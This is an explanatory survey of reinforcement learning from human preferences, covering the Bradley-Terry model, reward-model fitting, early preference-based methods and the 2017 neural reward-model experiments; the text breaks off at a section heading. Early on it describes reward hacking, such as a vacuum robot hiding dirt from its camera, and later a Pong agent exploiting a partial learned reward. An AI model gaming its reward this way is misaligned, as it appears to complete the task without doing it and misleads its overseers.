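# Reinforcement learning from human preferences, and its use for interpretable policies

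## How an agent can learn its goal from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human preferences is a family of methods for training an agent (such as a robot controller, a game player or a language model) when nobody can write its goal as a formula. People compare two pieces of the agent's behaviour and say which is better. A statistical model of their preferences is then used in place of the formula, and the agent learns to behave in ways that score highly under the model. The first such methods appeared in 2011. Chatbots are now the best-known products of the approach, but the ideas are easier to follow with a robot as the example.

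*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a robot that has to clean a table. At every moment the robot is in some *state*, which includes the positions of its arm and the sponge and what is still lying on the table. It chooses an *action*, such as a command to its motors, and the action leads to a new state. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose, which gives either one action for each state or a probability for each possible action in that state. One run from start to finish produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots$, and a short stretch of a trajectory is a *segment*.

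In ordinary reinforcement learning a designer supplies one more thing, a *reward* function $r(s,a)$ that attaches a number to each step. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write it as

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

for a trajectory $\tau$ of $H$ steps, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. (Everything below uses $\gamma = 1$, a plain sum.) The agent adjusts its policy by trial and error so as to make the expected return as high as it can.

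Someone has to write $r$, which is awkward in the table example because the reward can depend only on what the robot's sensors detect. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded once all the dirt is gone. It detects dirt only through a camera, so it may cover the dirt up instead of removing it. This is *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward without doing the task. The survey lists three other problems. Designers often add rewards for partial progress to guide the learner, and then have to balance this guidance against the goal itself. When there are several aims, designers have to decide how to weigh them against each other, such as how many crumbs are as bad as one broken glass. And some outcomes should never happen, such as the death of a patient in a cancer-treatment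 problem, but an infinitely negative reward breaks the standard algorithms, so the designer has to pick an arbitrary finite number.

But almost anyone who watches two attempts at cleaning the table can say which went better. The methods rely on people finding it easier to judge how well a task was done than to specify the task.

An alternative to asking for comparisons is to have a person demonstrate the task, then have the agent either copy the demonstration or work out which reward would explain it (*inverse reinforcement learning*). This requires a person who can do the task, which Christiano and colleagues point out is difficult when the machine has many joints and a body nothing like a human one. Kaufmann and colleagues add that demonstrations generally do not determine the reward, that the trained agent struggles to outperform its demonstrator, and that people often demonstrate something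 other than what they would want from a machine. With text, too, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to write an ideal one.

People could also score each attempt out of ten, but it is hard to keep the scores consistent. A judge who has spent the morning watching a robot drop plates will be generous to one that only smears the crumbs around, and may score the same smearing harshly a week later, when the robot has improved. In a comparison, the judge measures each attempt against the other. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people to give than scores in some domains, and just as useful for learning what people wanted.

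Comparisons convey little information, since a choice between two items carries at most one bit. A model that learns so little from each answer can attribute the choice to the wrong feature, such as the lighting in the clips where the table happened to end up clean. A numerical rating contains more information in theory, but Wirth and colleagues doubt whether people can convey the extra information reliably. They mention experiments in which mixing ratings and comparisons gave better results, but ask for more tests with human subjects.

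### From answers to a reward

The agent needs a number at every step and people supply only verdicts, so something has to connect the two. Usually it is the *Bradley-Terry model*. This gives each item a score $u$ and sets the probability that a person prefers item A to item B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{u_A}}{e^{u_A} + e^{u_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}.$$

The right-hand side is the *logistic function* of the difference in scores, often written $\sigma(u_A - u_B)$. Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1928 for rating chess players, and Bradley and Terry arrived at it independently in 1952 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*). The Elo system used in chess today is closely related.

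To apply the model to behaviour, we treat trajectories or segments as the items and their returns as the scores. The returns come from a *reward model* $\hat r$, a function fitted to people's answers that replaces the hand-written $r$. Suppose the reward model gives one attempt at the table a return of 3 and another a return of 2. The difference is 1, and $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.73$, so a person should prefer the first attempt about 73 times in 100. Only the difference matters, so returns of 103 and 102 also give 0.73, while returns of 6 and 4 give 0.88.

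One reason to use this curve, rather than another that rises from 0 to 1, is that it makes odds multiply, an argument Hamilton and colleagues trace to I. J. Good in 1955. If people prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, they should prefer A to C by 6 to 1. If we accept that rule and want a single score per item, we get the Bradley-Terry model.

Louis Thurstone had taken a different route in 1927. In his model each item produces a sensation in the person who judges it, the sensation varies from one occasion to the next according to a normal distribution, and the person picks whichever item happens to feel stronger. The simplest case, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in *Paired comparison model*, sets out, gives

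$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi(\mu_A - \mu_B),$$

where $\mu$ is the average sensation and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Replace the normal curve with the logistic one and the result is Bradley-Terry. A gap of 1 gives 0.84 here and not 0.73, but that is mostly a matter of units: divide the gap by about 1.7 and the normal version gives 0.72. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually fit data almost equally well, so the choice between them is largely one of convenience.

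Fitting the reward model means choosing $\hat r$ so that the answers people actually gave come out as probable as possible. Write $\tau_w$ for the winner of a comparison and $\tau_l$ for the loser. If the answers are independent, the probability of the whole set is a product with one factor, $\sigma(\hat R(\tau_w) - \hat R(\tau_l))$, for each comparison. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns a quantity to maximise into one to minimise:

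$$L(\hat r) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(\hat R(\tau_w^i) - \hat R(\tau_l^i)\big).$$

This is the *cross-entropy loss*. In the example above, a person adds $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$ to it by preferring the attempt with return 3, or $-\ln 0.27 = 1.31$ by preferring the other. The slope of the loss with respect to the difference in returns has size 0.27 for the first answer, which pushes the returns further apart, and 0.73 for the second, which pushes them together, so surprising answers change the model more than expected ones do. Liu and colleagues note that if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the procedure is logistic regression on the differences between the two items' features.

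Christiano and colleagues also let people call two segments equally good, in which case each answer gets half the weight and the loss pulls the two returns together. If someone says that the segments cannot be compared, they discard the pair. They also assume that a person answers at random 10 percent of the time. Under plain Bradley-Terry, a large enough gap between the returns makes a contrary answer practically impossible, but real people press the wrong button at some steady rate however obvious the choice. This assumption lowers the 0.73 to 0.71 and caps all predictions at 0.95.

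The person judges a whole clip, but the formula adds up the rewards of its individual steps, so the fit has to divide the credit among them. One comparison is not enough to do this, but over many comparisons, steps that often appear in preferred clips get high rewards, and steps that appear equally often in preferred and rejected clips get rewards near zero.

No number of comparisons can determine the zero point of the reward, because the formula uses only differences in score. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescale the learned rewards to an average of zero. But the choice of zero point can affect what the robot learns to do. If all the clips are equally long, adding a small amount to the reward every second fits the answers exactly as well as subtracting it. Yet a robot that gains reward every second has a reason to keep wiping forever, while one that loses reward every second has a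 reason to finish.

The gap between two items' scores measures how consistently people choose one over the other, not necessarily how much they care. If everyone prefers a spotless table to a table with one crumb, the fitted gap will be large, possibly larger than the gap for a broken glass that people disagree about. If an item wins every comparison, its best-fitting score is infinite. Hamilton and colleagues state the condition that rules this out: however the items are split into two groups, something in each group must have beaten something in the other at least once. In practice, people who fit reward models add a penalty on extreme values.

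### The training loop

Put together, the method is a loop of four steps.

1. Generate behaviour. The agent acts under its current policy and the program records the trajectories.
2. Query a person. The program picks two items from the record, shows them, and stores the answer. One such request is a *query*.
3. Fit the model. The computer adjusts the reward model to lower the loss over all the answers so far.
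4. Improve the policy. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent, with $\hat r$ where the hand-written reward would be.

The agent then generates new behaviour, and the cycle repeats. As the policy improves, it reaches states that none of the early clips contained, where the reward model's predictions are unreliable, and new queries are the way to correct them. Some methods instead collect all the answers at the start and go through the cycle only once.

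Wirth and colleagues divide the methods for step 3 into those that learn a numerical score, as here, those that learn only to predict which of two items a person would prefer, and those that learn a policy directly from the answers. A numerical score lets the program evaluate new behaviour without asking anybody. However, Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the model is fitted to predict comparisons, while the agent uses it as a target to maximise. A model that predicts comparisons well can still be a poor target.

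Descriptions of this loop often use the phrase "human in the loop". Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to human involvement at any of four phases: when specialists set up the problem, when experts guide the learning, when somebody decides whether the agent is ready, and when people use it. They argue that, in this wide sense, all reinforcement learning has a human in the loop. A narrower sense is more useful for training on comparisons: the person defines the goal during training but need not be there throughout. Kaufmann and colleagues survey only methods in which the agent never has to stop and wait for an answer. Someone can judge a batch of clips and leave while the agent carries on with the latest reward model. The phrase also doesn't imply that anybody approves the agent's actions after training.

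The approach has two names. The older is *preference-based reinforcement learning* (PbRL). *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) came into use around 2021, at first with the same meaning. The paper by Christiano and colleagues is now a standard citation for RLHF, although it used the term PbRL. Some researchers use PbRL only for methods that learn a policy directly and RLHF for those with a reward model, but others, including Wirth and colleagues, count reward learning as PbRL too. Kaufmann and colleagues propose what seems the most workable convention, in which PbRL covers relative judgments (comparisons and rankings) and RLHF also includes ratings, corrections, advice about actions, comments in ordinary language, and signals that people give unintentionally. In work on language models, "RLHF" nearly always means training on comparisons, so the two terms have largely the same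 meaning there.

### What people compare

The comparisons so far have been between stretches of behaviour. People can also compare single actions or entire policies, and the choice changes what the person has to know and what the algorithm has to infer.

To compare *actions in a state*, a person looks at one situation and says which of two moves is better. For example, if the robot's sponge is next to a full glass, should it push on or lift? Learning from the answers is easy, since the algorithm only has to take the preferred action in each state and generalise to states nobody asked about. But the question is hard for the person, because whether pushing on is wise depends on what the robot will do next. Wirth and colleagues stress that the person has to be familiar with the long-term outcomes of the actions. One remedy, described in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024),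 is to try each action from the same state, follow the current policy from there, and compare how the runs turn out.

(People can compare two states as well. Formally a preference between actions or between states is a special case of a preference between very short trajectories, so state comparisons need no separate treatment here.)

Comparing *trajectories*, or segments of them, is the most common form of query. It is easier for the person, who sees what happened and does not have to predict anything. But the algorithm has to work out which of many steps led to the person's preference. This is harder when the trajectories start in different states. If one clip opens with a nearly clean table and the other with a spilled bowl of soup, the person may be judging the initial mess rather than what the agent did. Wirth and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they knew of no algorithm able to handle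 trajectories with different initial states. In the same year, Christiano and colleagues used clips that generally began in different states, and reported that their method still worked on Atari games and simulated robots.

With language models, a choice between two answers can be seen as a comparison of actions or of trajectories. Liu and colleagues treat the user's prompt as the state and the complete answer as one action, so the choice compares two actions. If each word is an action instead, the same choice compares two trajectories. The loss formula is the same either way, provided the score is for the whole answer.

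A comparison of *whole policies* concerns the rule that chooses the actions. One method is to have each policy produce many trajectories, ask people to compare them in pairs, and prefer the policy whose trajectories win more often. But some properties of a policy do not appear in its behaviour. If a five-line policy and a five-hundred-line policy choose the same action in every state, they produce the same trajectories, and people cannot tell them apart from clips. Yet someone who has to check the policy before it is used will strongly prefer the shorter one. Milani, Zhang and colleagues, in *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences* (2025), argue that other properties, such as fairness, also belong to the whole policy and cannot be assessed from its parts in isolation. They therefore give each policy a score based on its properties, called a *policy-level utility*, and use it in place of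 the return in the Bradley-Terry formula. Utilities of 3 and 2 again give a probability of 0.73 that the first policy is preferred.

A person can judge a policy by its structure only if the structure is legible. An *interpretable policy* is one that a person can read and follow from state to action, and the usual example is a short decision tree. Consider a cart on a track with a pole hinged to its top, a standard exercise that *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes in detail. The state is four numbers: the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and velocity of the pole. The two actions are pushing the cart left and pushing it right. Each step earns a reward of 1, and the run ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart reaches the end of the track, or 200 steps have passed. A tree with three nodes has one test and two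 leaves. For example, it might push the cart right if the pole is swinging to the right, and left otherwise. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, obtained a tree of that size that kept the pole up for the full 200 steps. Researchers measure interpretability in several ways, and a tree with thousands of nodes would fail most of them, but a reader can tell from a three-node tree what the cart will do in any state without watching it run. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a small neural network for such a task typically has thousands of parameters, and reading them would not reveal which way the cart is about to go.

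## The first preference-based methods, 2011 to 2014

Before anyone trained agents on comparisons, some researchers had a person give the reward. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), in which a person watches the agent and presses one key to approve of what it is doing and another to disapprove. The program turns the key presses into numbers and fits a model that predicts the number for any action in any state. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted number.

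TAMER relies on the trainer to think ahead, so the agent doesn't add up future approval the way ordinary reinforcement learning adds up future reward. One test task was *mountain car*, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car in a valley has to rock back and forth until it has enough speed to climb out. A good trainer approves when the car rolls backwards to gather speed, even though it is moving away from the goal.

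The car chose a new action about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for a person to judge each one. The program therefore spread each key press over the two or three actions taken between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier. Nineteen people trained cars. On average, their agents did better than a well-tuned standard algorithm for the first five attempts, and about as well after that. In Tetris, where Knox and Stone allowed about ten minutes for practice and fifteen for the real training, nine people trained agents that cleared an average of 66 lines by the third game. The best automatic methods cleared hundreds of thousands, but they needed thousands of games and learned nothing in the first 500. Most of the trainers had stopped by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

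The trainer's numerical feedback is hard to interpret. If the trainer presses nothing, the action may have been neutral, or the trainer may have looked away or stopped training because they were satisfied, so TAMER ignores silence. Knox and Stone also suspected, but did not test, that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, the same drift that makes scores out of ten unreliable. To handle this, their model keeps adjusting to recent feedback. COACH, a method from 2017, instead takes approval to mean that an action was better than the agent's usual behaviour at the time.

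### Ranking the actions in each state

Two groups independently published the first methods for learning from comparisons in 2011, according to *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues, 2014). One group, Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, compared actions in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*.

1. Pick a sample of states.
2. In each state, run the current policy several times after each available action. Such a simulated run is a *rollout*.
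3. Compare the actions in pairs by their rollouts, and record a preference wherever one is clearly better.
4. Train a *label ranker*, a model that puts all the actions in order for any state. It consists of one small classifier for each pair of actions, so five actions need ten classifiers. Each classifier votes for one of its two actions, and the votes give the order.
5. Let the new policy take the top-ranked action in each state, and start again.

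In the taxonomy of Wirth and colleagues, the ranker is a preference model because it ranks actions without assigning them values. The ranking is enough to choose an action and to identify which alternatives are worth exploring.

An older method used the same rollouts but trained on a state only if one action beat all the others. With 17 possible pushes on a cart, two neighbouring ones were often equally good, and the older method then learned nothing from the state, even if both were far better than the other 15. Cheng and colleagues tested both methods on mountain car and pole balancing, with 3, 5, 9 and 17 actions. As the number of actions grew, the older method produced a good policy less often, while the new method's success rate stayed about the same.

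The program picks states at random and compares every pair of actions in each. Comparing just two actions per state also worked, but it produced fewer preferences from the same amount of simulation. Ten sets of rollouts give up to 20 preferences if they cover all five actions in two states, but only 5 if they cover two actions in each of five states. A *synthetic labeller*, a program that stands in for the person, answered the queries using the simulator's known rewards. The results therefore show that the learner makes good use of comparisons, but not how many a person would have to make.

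The need for preferences is clearer in the second test, a simple model of chemotherapy. The state is the size of a tumour and the level of toxicity in the patient's body, and the action is the month's dose. A dose of 1.0 reduces tumour size by 0.6 and raises toxicity by 0.6, before accounting for the way each makes the other worse. The patient's chance of dying within a month is about 13 percent if tumour size and toxicity add up to 2, and 63 percent if they add up to 4.

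Earlier researchers had trained a policy for this model with ordinary rewards. They needed four thresholds and eight scores, including a score of −60 for death, and noted that the choice strongly influenced the results. In the version that Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe, each month without a tumour earns 15, so dying costs exactly as much as four tumour-free months earn. It is hard to imagine a doctor defending that number, or any other. Cheng and colleagues replaced it with a rule for comparing two courses of treatment:

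- If the patient survives one and not the other, the one with the survivor is better.
- If the patient dies in both, there is no verdict.
- If the patient survives both, one is better only if its peak toxicity and its final tumour size are both at least as low.

Many pairs now have no winner. A method that needs a single number would fail here, but this one only has fewer training examples. After training on 1,000 simulated patients, Cheng and colleagues tested the policy on 200 new ones. No constant dose, or random mixture of constant doses, did better on both toxicity and tumour size. The success was modest, since a low constant dose was less toxic and a high one left a smaller tumour.

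*Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012), a longer paper from the same group, worked out the theory. Its example of ready-made preferences is chess, where commentators mark a blunder with "??" and a position in which White has the upper hand with "±". No one can say how many points "±" is worth, but it is clearly better for White than "=". The marks for moves and for positions are not interchangeable, because a brilliant move may only save a player from immediate defeat. The paper also defines when one policy is better than another, even if some of their trajectories cannot be compared. Roughly, for any given trajectory, the better policy must be at least as likely as the other to produce that trajectory or one preferable to it.

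### Ranking whole demonstrations

The other 2011 paper, *Preference-Based Policy Learning* by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, started from swarms of small robots. When the goal belongs to the whole swarm, a reward for a single robot is hard to write, and nobody can demonstrate what that robot should do, just as nobody could show one ant how to help its colony find food. But an observer can tell whether the swarm is doing better than before. In the paper's method, the robot demonstrates a complete policy, an expert ranks the demonstration against earlier ones, the program fits a score to the rankings, and the robot uses the score to find the next policy worth demonstrating.

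The score has to be a function of something. The robot's policy was a neural network with 121 weights, and a tiny change to one of them can turn a robot that steers left at a wall into one that steers right, so two nearly identical sets of weights can earn very different rankings. Akrour and colleagues described behaviour instead. The program records the readings of the sensors and motors at every step and groups similar readings into clusters. A demonstration then becomes a list $\mu$ of the fractions of time that the robot spent in each cluster, and its score is a weighted sum,

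$$J(\mu) = \sum_i w_i \mu_i .$$

The program chooses the weights so that the preferred demonstration in each pair scores higher, by at least 1 where possible. Each comparison adds $\max(0,\ 1 - (J(\mu_w) - J(\mu_l)))$ to the loss, where $w$ and $l$ mark the winner and the loser, and a penalty keeps the weights small. This is the loss of a *ranking support vector machine*. Once the winner is ahead by 1, the pair adds nothing, whereas the cross-entropy loss of the Bradley-Terry model would still add 0.31 at that margin and keep pushing the scores apart.

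In the survey's terms, this is a utility function. Between demonstrations, the robot uses it to test random variations of its best policy, seven at a time, and keeps the most promising. Clusters the robot has never visited have a weight of zero, so the score alone doesn't reward exploring them. The program therefore adds a bonus for behaviour unlike the earlier demonstrations, and raises the bonus when a new policy is the best so far.

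One experiment put a simulated robot in a maze. Its eight infrared sensors had a range of six centimetres, so they gave the same readings everywhere away from the walls. The robot reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 when the expert had to judge every candidate. This took more robot time, because the robot made about 70 practice runs for each demonstration. When two robots had to explore an arena together, the method reduced the number of demonstrations about tenfold. The program learned very little when it fitted the score to the network's weights instead of to behaviour.

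A year later, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, improved the choice of what to show next. After a handful of rankings, many different sets of weights $w$ fit the answers. The 2011 method picked one of them, while APRIL takes the whole range into account. It looks for the behaviour $u$ with the highest

$$\mathrm{EUS}(u) = \mathbb{E}_w\big[\max(w \cdot u,\ w \cdot u_{\text{best}})\big],$$

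where $u_{\text{best}}$ is the best demonstration so far and the average runs over all the weights that fit. The maximum is there because the expert can always reject the newcomer and keep the old favourite. Suppose that two sets of weights are equally plausible and that the favourite scores 3 under both. A safe candidate scoring 3.5 under both has an expected value of 3.5. A risky candidate that scores 5 under one and 0 under the other has an average score of only 2.5, but its expected value is $(5+3)/2 = 4$, so APRIL would show the risky one.

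Averaging over every possible $w$ takes too long, so the program fits the weights twice, once as if the expert had preferred the new candidate and once as if not. It gives more influence to the fit that agrees better with the earlier answers.

On mountain car and the cancer model, APRIL caught up with inverse reinforcement learning after only about 15 rankings, each a yes-or-no answer. Inverse reinforcement learning had needed seven rounds on mountain car and two on the cancer model, but it had started with a demonstration by an expert who could already do the task. A program gave APRIL its rankings, and in the cancer task it preferred whichever treatment ended with the lowest sum of tumour size and toxicity. Using a sum sets a fixed exchange rate between the two, which Cheng and colleagues had wanted to avoid, and it means that every pair of treatments has a clear winner. In *On-board Robot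 Interactive Training*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag applied the approach to a physical robot, the small two-wheeled e-puck, with a human expert giving the preferences.

### A probability for every policy

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), argued that judging whole demonstrations demands a lot of an expert. They instead used pairs of short clips, mostly 10 or 20 steps long, that start in the same state. Their program learned which *policy* the expert had in mind, without using a score for behaviour, and represented its uncertainty as a probability distribution over the policy's parameters $\theta$.

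To update the distribution, the program needs to know how likely each answer would be if a particular policy were the right one. Wilson and colleagues assume that the expert prefers the clip that looks more like what the right policy would have done. Let $d(\tau, \theta)$ be the average distance between clip $\tau$ and the clips that policy $\theta$ produces from the same starting state, adding up the differences in state and action at each step. Then

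$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \mid \theta) = \Phi\left(\frac{d(\tau_2, \theta) - d(\tau_1, \theta)}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ sets how often the expert errs. This is Thurstone's model with closeness to the target in place of the strength of a sensation.

The program uses Bayes' rule to learn from the answers. It starts with a broad distribution that favours small parameters, and multiplies the probability of each $\theta$ by the probability of every answer so far given that $\theta$. The resulting distribution has no simple formula, so the program draws a large sample of policies from it and returns the most probable one.

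The program also uses the distribution to choose queries, by one of two rules. In *query by disagreement*, it draws two policies from the distribution, runs both from the same state, and asks the expert only if the policies behave differently enough. In *expected belief change*, it generates many candidate queries, estimates how far each would shift the distribution, and asks the one with the largest expected shift. Expected belief change was slightly better on most tasks but took about ten times as much computing.

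Choosing queries by expected belief change helped more on some tasks than others. In mountain car, 50 queries chosen this way did as well as more than 500 random ones, because random policies often behave almost identically, which leaves the expert no basis for preferring one. But for a two-link robot that swings itself up into a handstand, 25 random queries were enough, so choosing them more carefully could save only a few. Random queries also did nearly as well for balancing a bicycle, perhaps because the program started every clip with the bicycle close to upright, where bad riding is easy to spot.

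These counts are probably optimistic, because the expert was again a program with a good policy built in, and it answered using the same formula that the learner assumed. A real person might not judge by distance. If the car can get out of the valley by going left first or right first, and the expert's policy goes left, the model treats a good clip that goes right as a bad one. Wirth and colleagues add that a sensible distance is hard to define in many domains, and that the straight-line distance they used works poorly for states with many dimensions. The broader idea of learning a policy from comparisons without a separate score was used again years later to train language models.

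### Racing

Busa-Fekete and colleagues also learn a policy directly, but they need neither a distance nor a description of behaviour. They start from an *evolution strategy*, which generates a batch of candidate policies (seven in their main experiment), keeps the best three, and generates the next batch from those. The search uses only the information about which candidates are best, not their actual scores, and comparisons can supply that information.

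To estimate how often one policy's trajectories beat another's, the program runs each policy $n$ times, compares every trajectory of the first with every trajectory of the second, and counts a pair as half a win if neither trajectory is preferred. The first policy is better if its win rate is above one half. If $n$ is too small, the search keeps the wrong policies, and if it is too large, most of the runs go to candidates that were obviously bad after the first few.

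Racing settles this as it goes along. After each new round of runs, the program puts a margin of error around the estimated win rate $\hat s$:

$$\hat s \pm \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n} \ln \frac{2}{\delta}} ,$$

where $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of being wrong. Suppose that one policy is winning 70 percent of its comparisons and that $\delta = 0.05$. After 20 runs of each policy the margin is 0.30, so the true win rate could be anywhere from 0.40 to 1, and the race goes on. After 50 runs the margin is 0.19. The whole interval, from 0.51 to 0.89, now lies above one half, and the program can stop comparing the two. Close contests take much longer, since halving the lead over one half quadruples the number of runs. (The real margins are wider than this, because the program checks many pairs many times and has to share the allowance for error among them.)

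The program selects a policy as soon as it is practically certain to finish in the top three, and discards one as soon as it is practically certain not to, so it does not have to settle the comparison between every pair. The number of runs per policy is also capped. The cap starts at 3, rises by a quarter whenever a race ends undecided, and never exceeds 100.

Policy A can beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, as in rock, paper, scissors. The method therefore ranks policies by how many others each one beats, a rule from voting theory.

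On the cancer model, with the same survival-first rule as Cheng and colleagues, no other method tested had both lower toxicity and a smaller final tumour. In a version of the model in which fewer patients die, the two preference-based methods earned no more of the numerical reward than constant or random doses did, yet more of their patients survived than under any other method, including those trained on the reward itself. Busa-Fekete and colleagues conclude that the reward did not represent the real objective.

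The weakness of these methods is the number of comparisons they need. Each method trained on up to 10,000 simulated treatments, and comparing two policies with 50 runs each takes $50 \times 50 = 2{,}500$ comparisons. At five seconds per answer, a person would need about three and a half hours to decide between two policies. Wirth and colleagues point out that the program also cannot reuse the answers, because the next batch contains new policies. This did not matter in the experiments, because a program answered instantly by applying the survival rule. Busa-Fekete and colleagues suggested training a model to imitate the expert and answer some of the queries in the expert's place. A decade later, researchers again compared whole policies, this time in the form of decision trees.

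### Small problems and many queries

Some of these methods needed few queries partly because their problems were small, and none of their representations would have worked with camera images. Mountain car and the cancer model have two state variables each. The largest policy that Wilson and colleagues trained had 100 parameters, and they chose its state features by hand. Akrour and colleagues avoided hand-picked features, but the number of clusters in their description of behaviour grows exponentially as the clusters become finer, which they called the main limitation of their approach.

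Methods that assumed less about the problem needed more feedback. Busa-Fekete and colleagues used neither a distance function nor a description of behaviour, but needed thousands of comparisons. Cheng and colleagues needed a simulator that could restart from any state and try every action there. A whole demonstration yields one bit of information, however long it is. Akrour and colleagues noted that an expert may like or dislike a trajectory because of some fragment of it, and proposed learning preferences about the fragments.

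## Neural reward models for games and robots, from 2017

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues extended learning from comparisons to much larger problems by using neural networks for both the policy and the reward model. Their agents learned to play Atari games from the screen image and to control simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. People compared clips of one to two seconds, which are quick to judge. Christiano's team collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues had, in less than ten times as much human time.

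### A reward network for short clips

For an Atari game, the reward network takes in the last four screen images, because a single image would not show which way a ball is moving. Each image is shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. The network outputs one number, the reward for that moment. The program runs the network on each of the 25 steps in a clip, adds up the rewards, and puts the totals for the two clips into the Bradley-Terry formula, with the 10 percent allowance for random answers. It then adjusts the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, so nobody has to specify which pixels matter.

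A network this flexible can memorise a few thousand answers. To prevent this, the program holds out $1/e$ of the answers (about 37 percent) from training. It adjusts a penalty on large weights to keep the loss on the held-out answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the rest.

The program trains three reward networks, each on its own random sample of the answers. It rescales their outputs and averages them to get the agent's reward. To choose queries, it draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs, computes each network's prediction of which clip a person will prefer, and shows people the pairs for which the predictions vary most. If the three networks put the chance that a person will prefer the left-hand clip at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, at least two of them must be substantially wrong, and an answer will help to correct them. If all three put it at 0.5, they may be right that the clips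 are equally good.

The agent trains while people compare clips of its behaviour and a program fits the reward network to their choices, so the reward changes as the agent learns from it. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the policy using only its latest behaviour and then discard that data. Rewards from an outdated network soon stop affecting the updates. The system queries people most often at the start. In the robot tasks, a quarter of all comparisons show the movements of an untrained policy, and the query rate then declines as training continues.

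### Results on tasks with a known score

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the agent and used only to grade the result. In the Atari games, they covered the on-screen score with a black patch. Robot runs normally end when the robot falls over, which reveals part of the goal, so they let the runs continue and added a penalty for falling to the hidden reward.

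Contractors gave most of the human answers, taking three to five seconds per query, and they followed instructions rather than their own taste. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, they had to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and break ties by height. So these experiments test whether people can pass on a goal that somebody has already defined.

On the eight robot tasks, 700 human answers were enough to come close to training on the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. With 1,400 synthetic answers, the agents did slightly better than with the true reward, which is surprising because the synthetic labeller had no other information. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also gave credit for behaviour that usually comes before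 a high reward. On Ant, a four-legged robot, human answers clearly beat synthetic ones. The contractors' first instruction was to check whether the robot was standing upright, and rewarding this early on helped.

The Atari games were harder. In BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on 3,300 synthetic answers matched or nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. In Seaquest and Q\*bert they came close but learned more slowly, and in Breakout and Space Invaders they never caught up. Agents trained on 5,500 human answers per game mostly did as well as, or slightly worse than, agents trained on the same number of synthetic answers, and often about as well as agents trained on 40 percent fewer. With human answers, the agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, training on human answers worked better than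 training on the true reward. An agent that explores at random rarely passes another car, so it rarely scores, but the contractors gave it credit for getting closer to one.

Each result from human answers comes from a single training run, so small differences from the results with synthetic answers could be luck. One of the researchers did the judging for two of the eight robot tasks.

The method was meant for behaviour that has no written reward. The Hopper robot learned from 900 queries, in less than an hour, to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 queries. In Enduro, the agent learned from about 1,300 queries to drive level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background confused it. The researchers answered these queries themselves, and the evidence is video because these behaviours have no score.

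Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers cost about \$36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing cost about \$25. They concluded that reducing the number of queries further would bring little benefit, but later researchers appear to have disagreed.

### Taking the method apart

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, using a synthetic labeller to give the answers. When they collected all the answers at the start, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never tried to win any, so the ball went back and forth in the same pattern indefinitely. The reward network had seen only an untrained agent's play and had learned only part of the true reward, and the agent then maximised that part.

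Asking people to compare single steps instead of clips also worked much worse on the robot tasks. The network learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. People need a moment to understand even a very short clip, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which the time taken to judge a clip had begun to grow in proportion to its length.

In another test, the program fitted the network to the exact total reward of each clip instead of to comparisons. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, even though exact totals contain far more information, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the totals were hard to fit. In Atari, where the researchers kept only the sign of each reward, neither version was consistently better.

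The result for query selection was disappointing. In some tasks, choosing queries by disagreement did worse than choosing them at random.

### Adding demonstrations

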